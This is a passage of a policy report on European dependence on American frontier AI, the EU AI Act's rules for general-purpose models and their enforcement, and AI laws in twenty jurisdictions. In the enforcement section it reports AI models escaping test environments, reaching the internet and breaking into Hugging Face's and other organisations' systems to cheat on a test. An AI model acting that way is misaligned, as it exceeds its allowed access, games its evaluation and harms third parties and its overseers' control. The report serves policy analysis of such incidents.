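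The invented economy of Norvia gives a rough idea of what a longer interruption would have cost. Norvia gains €20 billion a year from foreign AI, or €16 billion after paying its suppliers. Suppose the newest models account for a tenth of the €20 billion, and Norvia pays about the same for older ones.

| What Norvia loses | 19 days | One year |
|---|---|---|
| The newest models only | €0.1 billion | €2 billion |
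| All foreign AI, with no substitute | €0.8 billion | €16 billion |

The June interruption belongs in the top left corner. The figure for a year without the newest models is probably too low, because it assumes the gap stays the same. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A country cut off for that long might have to defend its power grid with older models than its attackers use. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy £1.9 billion, about as much as Norvia's loss for the whole year.

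### The case for treating it as a brief disruption

Importers can reasonably answer that the system worked. The government acted on a security worry, the company fixed the problem, and public access was restored within three weeks. Nobody used the cut-off to extract a concession from Britain or the EU. It affected American customers equally, which gave the US government a reason to hurry. On this view, so short an interruption doesn't show that a country must build its own models, just as a factory's longer wait for a spare part doesn't show that its country must make its own machines.

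The figures in the earlier worked example are a good reason not to panic. They imply that an EU-sized bloc should build its own frontier developer only if it sees at least a one-in-eight chance each year of losing all foreign AI. The June interruption was much smaller. The EU lost access to two models from one company, including Fable 5 for 19 days, though this should still raise anyone's estimate of the risk of a total loss.

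The episode is less reassuring about future interruptions. Information Age reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. Americans also lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that expects more such orders has a reason to start checking nationality. It could then comply while keeping its American customers, and the US government would face much less pressure at home to relent. The return of Mythos 5 in June already resembled this, since American organisations got access first.

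The two readings fit different uses of AI. A short interruption to the newest model is only a nuisance for a tax office, so adopting foreign AI remains sensible there. But it is hard for the people who protect banks and power grids to plan when the US government can interrupt their access by letter, even if it rarely does so.

### The European response

European governments drew the second conclusion, at least in public. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the cut-off showed that the country needed more "sovereign AI capability". According to RUSI, a group of British companies, including the defence contractors BAE Systems and Babcock, announced they would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

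The European Commission also published its technology sovereignty package in June. A package this large takes many months to write, so the order can't have caused it, though it gave the Commission a much better argument for it. RUSI picks out two parts that concern AI: an Open Source Strategy, which includes developing AI tools in Europe, and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to increase the EU's capacity to build the infrastructure that frontier AI needs. The strategy is a statement of intent, and the act would be binding only once the European Parliament and the national governments have agreed on it, which often takes more than a year. Data centres would still need public or private funding.

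In July the EU issued a plan, not a law, on AI and cybersecurity, the area most exposed in June. The Commission and ENISA are also preparing a blueprint for "structured access" to advanced models, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It includes a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026. This is modest but well aimed, since the EU spent much of the summer negotiating the conditions for using a model safely. With the platform in place, it could accept the next offer in days.

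The *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, an independent proposal from September, is far more ambitious. It calls for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. It has no legal force, but Snabe, the Commission's envoy, included the same share in his report two months later.

A share of the world total is a hard target because other countries are building too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the capacity in its data set in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves 10% for all other countries. If the EU had half of that 10%, it would have to triple its share to meet the target. If world capacity also grew tenfold by 2030, EU capacity would have to grow thirtyfold.

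Computing capacity would not have helped against the June order, because the order applied to the models. A data centre in Lyon can run Fable 5 only if Anthropic is allowed to offer it there. European data centres can run open-weight models, which offer real protection because nobody can recall their parameters once they are public. But the best of those models are Chinese, and the chips in the data centres come from an American company that is itself subject to export controls.

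### A laboratory with a billion euros

The most direct plan to build is the European Future AI Lab, announced in December 2026. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, almost a year after the cut-off.

€1 billion is a lot of money for a research institute but very little for a frontier developer. Anthropic would use it up in six days at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, or in three weeks if it paid only for research and development. Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier project is more than 400 times as large.

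A single training run is cheaper than these comparisons suggest. Crossing California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about five times the computing that Mistral used for Large 4, or about 29 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost about €100 million, a tenth of the lab's initial funding. The EU would then host a frontier developer under Schwab and colleagues' definition, and would no longer count as a middle power. But its model might still be well behind the best ones, because most of the money goes on the experiments before the final run, the people who design them, and the next model.

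The budget would go further on narrower tasks. The lab could adapt open-weight models to European languages and industries, check them for hidden faults, or build a network-defence model that no foreign government could switch off. It could also try a cheaper training method, which might fail but would fit the budget. The lab could not realistically catch up with Anthropic by using Anthropic's own methods unless the €1 billion is followed by instalments many times larger.

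### Buying from one another

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes instead that middle powers commit to buying AI from each other. The commitments would be binding, so that a new government couldn't quietly drop them, and reciprocal, so that each country gained customers abroad in return for opening its own contracts. For example, Canadian ministries might buy from Mistral and French ones from Cohere.

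This addresses a weakness in the Commission's "buy European" approach, which is voluntary and limited to one continent. A developer can borrow against a signed ten-year contract but not against a government's encouragement. If eighteen countries like Norvia each spent €4 billion a year on foreign AI and reserved a tenth of it for each other's companies, those companies would receive about €7 billion a year. That is seven times the new lab's initial funding, but only about an eighth of what Anthropic spends. The actual total would probably be lower, because €4 billion per country was a high estimate.

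The arrangement would require ministries to use models that trail the best ones, which is the danger Leicht sees in national champions. Countries without an AI company would pay for it and sell nothing, unless the deal also covered other goods such as chips, data centres or software. Trade law is another obstacle. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States all belong to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which generally forbids members to discriminate against each other's suppliers in the contracts it covers. The agreement has an exception for national security, and the United States would find it awkward to object to its use, having cited national security itself in June.

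The proposal makes most sense for products that don't need to be the best available. A shared contract for translation or document search would keep several developers in business with little loss of quality for users. But in cyber defence, where the June interruption hurt governments, it would tie them to weaker tools.

### Insurance for adoption

None of these plans replaces the strategy of using AI. The Commission held its Apply AI summit in November as planned, and the lab's initial funding is about the same as the budget of the Apply AI Strategy. A country that meant to stop relying on foreign models would spend very differently. Building is better understood as insurance against losing access to those models, and should be judged by whether that protection is worth its price.

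On the earlier figures, eighteen countries like Norvia gain €288 billion a year from foreign AI after paying for it. Suppose they see a 5% chance each year of a lasting loss of the whole gain. The expected loss is then about €14 billion a year, and a lab that cost €1 billion a year would need to preserve only 7% of the gain to pay for itself. But only what the lab adds to existing open-weight models counts, and those models would already preserve much of the gain at no cost to Europe. If the lab's model were no better than Kimi, that money would buy very little beyond protection against a Chinese decision to stop publishing such models.

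Cheaper precautions should therefore come first. Public bodies can follow Leicht's advice on software that works with several suppliers' models. They can also keep an open-weight model installed and tested on computers in Europe, and practise switching to it. A ministry that had done this before the June 12 cut-off would have switched models and carried on working. Neither these steps nor a lab with €1 billion would give defenders a model as good as Mythos 5, so for that one use Europe still depends on being offered access.

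## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

Europe depends on American models, but the EU still regulates the companies that make them. The AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. None of the other nineteen jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined legally requires developers to evaluate their models. If any middle power can influence frontier developers by law, the EU probably can.

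### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which is vague, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A model normally counts if its developer used at least 10²³ operations to train it and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. It must also be competent at a wide range of tasks, so a large model that only forecasts the weather would not count.

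Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, have heavier duties. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category if it is just as capable, according to *Article 51* in the Commission's online edition of the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Mistral's Large 4 is probably above the threshold, so the heavier duties would apply to Europe's leading developer as well as to American ones.

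The rules cover anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, regardless of the company's nationality (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

### What developers have to do

Article 53 of the Act sets four duties for developers of general-purpose models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists three of them: keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. The fourth is giving companies that build on a model the information they need. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

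Article 55 adds four more duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on

The risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. But Article 55 doesn't set a required number of tests or an acceptable level of risk.

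### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework explaining how it will identify risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that limit. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough. It must usually let independent outsiders test the model too. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

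By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta didn't sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The large Chinese developers didn't sign either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. Signatories can use the Code as a recognised way to show that they comply, while Meta, which refused to sign, has to find its own. The Commission has also warned that companies that don't sign can expect more questions.

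xAI's choice is informative. It objected to the copyright chapter but accepted the safety chapter, which suggests that the safety chapter asked for little that xAI considered expensive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so their signatures are weak evidence that it changed what they do.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through the AI Office. It usually starts with an informal "structured dialogue" and can then take stronger steps:

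1. **Request information.** The Commission can demand the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance (the European Commission's *Article 91*).
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so (the European Commission's *Article 92*).
3. **Request changes.** The Commission can ask the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (the European Commission's *Article 93*). It can also make a developer's promises binding.
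4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission broad power to evaluate models. It can demand source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and all the access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see how the evaluators test its model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

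These powers are far greater than those of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the EU has few people to use them. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On either count, a few dozen people have to check the work of companies that spend billions of dollars a year on research.

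Anthropic, for example, has revenue of $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion (€1.8 billion). The company spends that much in 11 days, but it is also about 40% of its EU revenue, estimated earlier at €4.5 billion a year. If a duty cost Anthropic €200 million a year, breaking it would save money only if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were below about 11%. Withdrawal from the EU market is the stronger threat, because Anthropic could lose all of its EU revenue.

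### How a European rule could spread

The EU's rules matter more for frontier governance if they also change models outside Europe. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels Effect". It can happen when companies find it easier to follow an EU rule everywhere, or when other governments copy the rule.

For companies, it comes down to two comparisons. Let:

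- *R* be the company's EU revenue, after the cost of serving EU customers
- *C* be the cost of meeting the rule in the EU
- *S* be the extra cost of running a separate version for the EU
- *W* be the extra cost of applying the rule everywhere else

The company stays in the EU if *R* > *C*, and applies the rule everywhere if *S* > *W*. (Strictly, *C* should include the smaller of *S* and *W*, because the company has to pay one of them to stay.)

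Suppose an American developer has an *R* of €1 billion a year. All the figures are invented.

| Rule (€ million a year) | *C* | *S* | *W* | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety report | 10 | 2 | 20 | Complies only in the EU |
| Filter out risky requests | 20 | 15 | 200 | Complies only in the EU |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous tasks | 100 | 400 | 50 | Complies everywhere |
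| Pay for all harm the model causes | 1,200 | 5 | 5,000 | Leaves the EU |

A company limits the safety report to Europe because it can easily write one for a single regulator, and publishing it worldwide might help competitors or people suing the company. It also limits the filter to Europe, because the filter would annoy customers elsewhere by blocking harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did in the summer. Training the model differently costs more than the filter, but the company makes that change worldwide because maintaining two models would cost even more. Whether a rule spreads therefore depends on how easily the company can treat Europe separately, while the rule's cost determines whether the company stays in Europe at all.

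### Whether AI rules can stop at the border

Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about how large *S* is for AI. Christoph (2026) argues that AI developers can easily vary their compliance by market. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. By contrast, an AI developer can offer the same model everywhere but give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else much less.

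Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it. Customising models for each market is expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide standard for the companies that signed it.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than it seems. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually require changing the model itself, though only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. Iradukunda's argument is strongest for security. A thief who steals a model's weights from a computer in Texas has the same model that Europeans use, so a developer gains little by protecting only the European copy. The argument applies similarly to outside testing, because a fault that testers find for the AI Office exists in every country where the model is used.

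But developers can comply with some model-level rules in Europe alone. A developer can switch on a filter only for European users, or release a model in Europe two months late while the AI Office examines it. By waiting, the developer loses some European sales but doesn't have to build a second model. A rule that requires only more checks before release could therefore delay Europe's access without making the model safer anywhere else.

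### Changes in developers' safety documents

The Code may have influenced Google DeepMind's safety framework. The Code requires developers to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. In September 2025, two months after the Code came out, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. But DeepMind had studied manipulation for years and might have added it anyway. OpenAI would be a better test, because in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, so adding it back would mean reversing a decision.

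Anthropic's documents support Christoph's view of paperwork. In December 2025, the company published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California's law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A developer that can write a framework for one American state can also write one for the EU.

The evidence on incident reports is better. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act after its models hacked, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI might have told the public anyway, but it would have had little reason to file a report with the EU if the law didn't require one.

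Developers have done worse at disclosing their training data. A year after the duty to publish summaries of it took effect, many had published only sketchy ones or none at all. Euractiv reports that the Commission had to send questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Some of them may not have taken the duty seriously while the Commission could not fine them.

### California and New York

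American states could also spread European rules by copying them. Like the Code, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But the order of events doesn't support the idea that the states simply copied the Code.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework |
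| February 2024 | A California senator, Scott Wiener, introduces SB 1047, which would require safety protocols |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | The Code's first draft appears |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 9, 2025 | Wiener announces that SB 53 will now require safety frameworks |
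| July 10, 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act after agreeing changes that bring it closer to SB 53 |

The companies had the idea of safety frameworks first, and California tried to make something similar compulsory before the Code had a first draft. When Wiener expanded SB 53, he credited an expert group that the governor had appointed. The group knew about the EU's work, as did the companies and officials involved, so the Code's drafts may have influenced the bill indirectly.

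The wording of California's SB 53 also suggests that it was not copied directly from the EU's AI Act. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that the two laws use different categories of harm. SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's rules. New York's final law seems to draw more on California's law than on the EU's rules.

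The similarity could still help the EU. If California already requires a developer to have a framework, meeting the EU's version adds less cost, and the developer has less reason to oppose it.

### Products kept out of Europe

The formula predicts that some companies will leave. The best-known case is Meta, which announced in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which can work with images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. In April 2025, the licence for Llama 4 barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using its multimodal models directly.

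Meta's decision fits the formula because the company gave its Llama models away and earned little from them in Europe, so even a modest legal risk could outweigh that income. But its dispute in 2024 was mainly about using Europeans' posts as training data, which is a question of privacy law, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models didn't start until August 2025.

Other delays also had different causes. Google held back its Bard chatbot in 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed EU competition law for the late arrival of its AI features. The EU agency ENISA waited months for Mythos during negotiations over access to the restricted model. None of these cases shows a developer withholding a frontier model because of Article 53 or Article 55.

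Developers have stayed in the European market, which suggests that the duties still cost them less than they earn there. Their staying doesn't show that the duties are useful, since companies also stay when a rule requires almost nothing.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

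Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with the evaluators' advice, and how developers monitor a model after release. It did not write to every developer, because it was already talking closely with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

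The hardest case began before the AI Office's powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three organisations.

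Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The exact date of these requests is unclear. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October, but Virkkunen's description of their topics closely matches the August round.

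On October 9, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), its members warned that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

By December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, found a violation or imposed a fine. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies, but Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that it was preparing to open proceedings that month or in January.

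### Whether the Act covers an escape from testing

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release.

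Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from testing as putting it into service. He says lawmakers never imagined agents that escape during tests. His reading follows the ordinary meaning of the text, and a company should be able to tell from the law when its duties begin.

A Commission official said the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison is a reason to make someone responsible, but it doesn't show that the Act gives the AI Office that responsibility. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption, but this gives the Commission little support because the Act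 uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accident doesn't fit that description well.

The Commission has a narrower argument that looks stronger. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Once a developer sells a model in the EU, it must assess and reduce that model's risks, and the Act's preamble says it should do so over the model's whole life. If the model is on the market, the AI Office could therefore use the escape as evidence when judging whether the developer took the model's behaviour in testing seriously in its risk assessment.

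The timing of the incidents could also affect whether the exemption applies. Stan identifies one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, Sol, which OpenAI had planned for general release on July 9. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the exemption would be much harder to apply to it. Bot Mutiny cites Euronews as saying that both incidents happened before the models were released in the EU.

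If Scannell is right, the EU's rules don't apply to a model while its developer is first discovering what it can do. The AI Office would have to wait to act until the developer sold the model in Europe, even if the model had already attacked a European business.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the draft Code, Bloomberg reported. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets.

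The threats in August and December were mostly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, rather than general-purpose models. They still give the Commission a reason to hesitate before fining an American developer. A fine of €1.8 billion might bring tariffs that cost European exporters more than that, and the exporters would complain to their own governments. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen already tense relations with American developers.

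American regulators have made this case easier for the EU. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. Virkkunen publicly confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests on the same day. The US government would find it awkward to call the EU's questions an attack on American business while one of its own agencies was asking similar ones.

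### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

European companies also wanted relief from the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and dozens of other companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, including its duties on general-purpose models. The Commission let those duties start on time, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends parts of the Act and took effect on July 27, 2026.

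The Omnibus delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Those rules were due in August 2026 and now start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also extended some of the help for small companies to slightly larger ones.

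The Omnibus kept the main rules for frontier developers. The European Commission's online edition of the law marks every passage the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 51 (the systemic-risk threshold), Article 91 (information requests) or Article 92 (evaluations). The AI Office received its powers on August 2, 2026, the date set in the original law.

Who benefits from the Omnibus's delay to the AI Act matters for Leicht's argument that the Act is faltering. The delay mostly helps companies that build or use AI applications, many of them European, which fits the Commission's aim of faster adoption. American developers of general-purpose models benefited much less. If pressure from Washington had been the main reason for the Omnibus, one would expect the opposite. The lack of finished technical standards for high-risk systems and complaints from European industry explain the delay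 better.

### How much influence the EU has gained

The evidence supports level 3 of the four levels of influence, but only for changes that are fairly easy for developers to make. OpenAI reported an incident to a foreign regulator under a foreign law. Developers that signed the safety chapter also agreed to give the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, which no American law required when they signed. These are real changes in conduct that other causes don't easily explain.

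There is no evidence of level 4 so far. No developer is known to have delayed a frontier model worldwide, given up a profitable capability or rebuilt its testing systems because of the AI Act. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic now isolates its tests more strictly, the EU may not be the cause. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating both companies, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, and neither company wants another escape.

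The formal proceedings could provide a clearer test, if the Commission opens them. Suppose the Commission made OpenAI promise to cut every test environment off from the internet, OpenAI objected that this would slow its research, and no American authority had asked for the same thing. If OpenAI then complied, the EU would have reached level 4, probably for models used everywhere, since OpenAI has no separate European laboratory for testing them.

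## AI laws in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Middle powers other than the EU also write rules for AI. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a count of the relevant laws, official guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills in twenty jurisdictions. They found hundreds, but hardly any that oblige a model developer to do anything. Outside the EU, South Korea comes closest to imposing such obligations.

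### How the researchers counted

The sample consists of the EU and nineteen countries. Four are in Europe (France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), six in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and two in the Middle East (Israel and the UAE). The researchers wanted countries from every region and took account of the languages they could read. To check that the countries varied enough, they scored each on six measures, including economic weight, computing resources and diplomacy. The scores ranged from 3.4 out of 10 for Kenya to 8.2 for France. Because the researchers picked the sample deliberately, their percentages describe these twenty jurisdictions, not middle powers in general.

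They then searched for documents that either define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or respond to its particular risks. They found 101. Within these they looked for "provisions", passages that tell someone to do or not do something, in four areas:

1. **Risk assessment:** working out how a model could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
2. **Evaluation:** testing what a model does, or checking claims about it.
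3. **Prohibitions:** banning certain uses or abilities, and watching for violations.
4. **Incident reporting:** notifying someone after serious harm, such as a death.

If Norvia required developers to test whether their models can attack power grids, the rule would count as evaluation, but a rule requiring a yearly audit without saying what the auditor should examine would not. Each section of a document normally counts once, however demanding it is, so the totals measure the amount of text and not its strength. The researchers left out defence, court rulings and companies' own promises.

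Schwab and colleagues also recorded an absence where they found no provision, but only after completing a fixed search and asking an outside expert to check the country's results. In most inventories of AI policy, a blank can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences. South Africa had no provisions, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026.

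### Many rules, few of them binding

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, though Germany is one of the sixteen only if EU law is counted. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law that is in force, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Whom they mainly bind |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 26 | Model developers and companies that use AI |
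| Brazil | 18 | Courts, election campaigns and offenders |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online platforms and offenders |
| South Korea | 8 | "AI business operators", including developers |
| Seven others | 21 | Various, but no developer has to assess or test a model |

Brazil's second place is therefore a little misleading. Its binding rules cover matters such as how judges use AI and who may distribute faked campaign videos, and almost none of them require anything of OpenAI.

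Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Schwab and colleagues name nine: Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland. The tenth is presumably the UAE, whose only binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai. France and Germany still have binding rules, because the EU's AI Act applies there directly.

Most of the prohibitions, 90 of 127, ban a use of AI, such as faking a candidate's voice, and only 24 ban an ability. This matters for frontier models because a government can test for a dangerous ability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody breaks it. The researchers found one prohibition that deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

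Incident reporting has the fewest provisions, with 27. Only three of these set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are EU rules, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report problems with their own AI within 72 hours.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted much stronger bills that would make developers assess and test their models, but none has passed. Brazil's has been before its legislature since 2023, and two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

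### Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea passed its law in January 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). That claim is hard to defend, since the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months when the law took effect, and California's Senate Bill 53 for three weeks.

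The Act covers three kinds of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label what it produces. "High-impact" AI is AI used in sensitive areas such as hospitals, nuclear plants, hiring and lending, and its operators must manage risks, keep records and let a human intervene. The third kind, "high-performance" AI, is the one that matters for frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* sets out three conditions for it, all of which a system must meet:

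- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it uses the most advanced technology
- its risks could significantly affect people's safety and basic rights

The EU's threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, and a developer above it faces heavier duties unless it can show that they shouldn't apply. Mistral's Large 4 therefore probably falls under the EU's heavier duties but not South Korea's. The Korean ministry in charge chose its threshold partly because American rules used the same one. An analysis from the Taiwanese university NYCU finds that other articles of the Korean Act are similar to ones in the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill, C-27. But Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in their sample had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. On this evidence, governments have copied the EU's approach to risky uses more readily than its approach to powerful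 models.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the operator of a high-performance system to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a decree puts the duties into operation, ministry notices specify what to document and when to file it, and non-binding guidelines add checklists and examples. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticizes the Act for barely explaining which company in the supply chain each duty binds. An "AI business operator" can be the American company that trained a model or the Korean one that built a product on it.

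Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at only 30 million won, about $21,000, which Anthropic takes in every ten seconds. The Act allows fines for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and disobeying a ministry order. The ministry could therefore fine a developer that skipped its risk assessment only if the developer also disobeyed an order. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year on investigations and fines, although the duties already apply, as 정 (2026) points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a lawyer's column.

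*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, objects to the law's blunt compute threshold and to reporting that checks procedure more than results. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, considers the law weak. These criticisms are compatible, because a rule can create paperwork without changing much. The American trade association CCIA (2025) listed labelling, high-impact AI and impact assessments as its serious concerns about the draft decree. If companies object most to the duties that burden them most, the safety duty for frontier models was probably not among the most burdensome.

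### Whether Korea makes developers test their models

Schwab and colleagues appear to contradict themselves about Korea. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Later they list Article 30 of the Korean Act as one of only two binding evaluation provisions that apply to the company that built the model, and they credit Korea with binding "assessment and evaluation duties". They don't reconcile these statements.

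The text of the Act mostly resolves the problem. Article 30, which is about government support for voluntary testing and certification, asks companies that develop or offer high-impact AI to "make efforts" to have it certified beforehand. The later passage is right about the article's form, since it is part of a statute and therefore binding law. But a company that never gets certified has not clearly broken it, so the abstract is right about its force. The article applies to AI in sensitive uses, such as a hiring tool, and not to frontier models as such.

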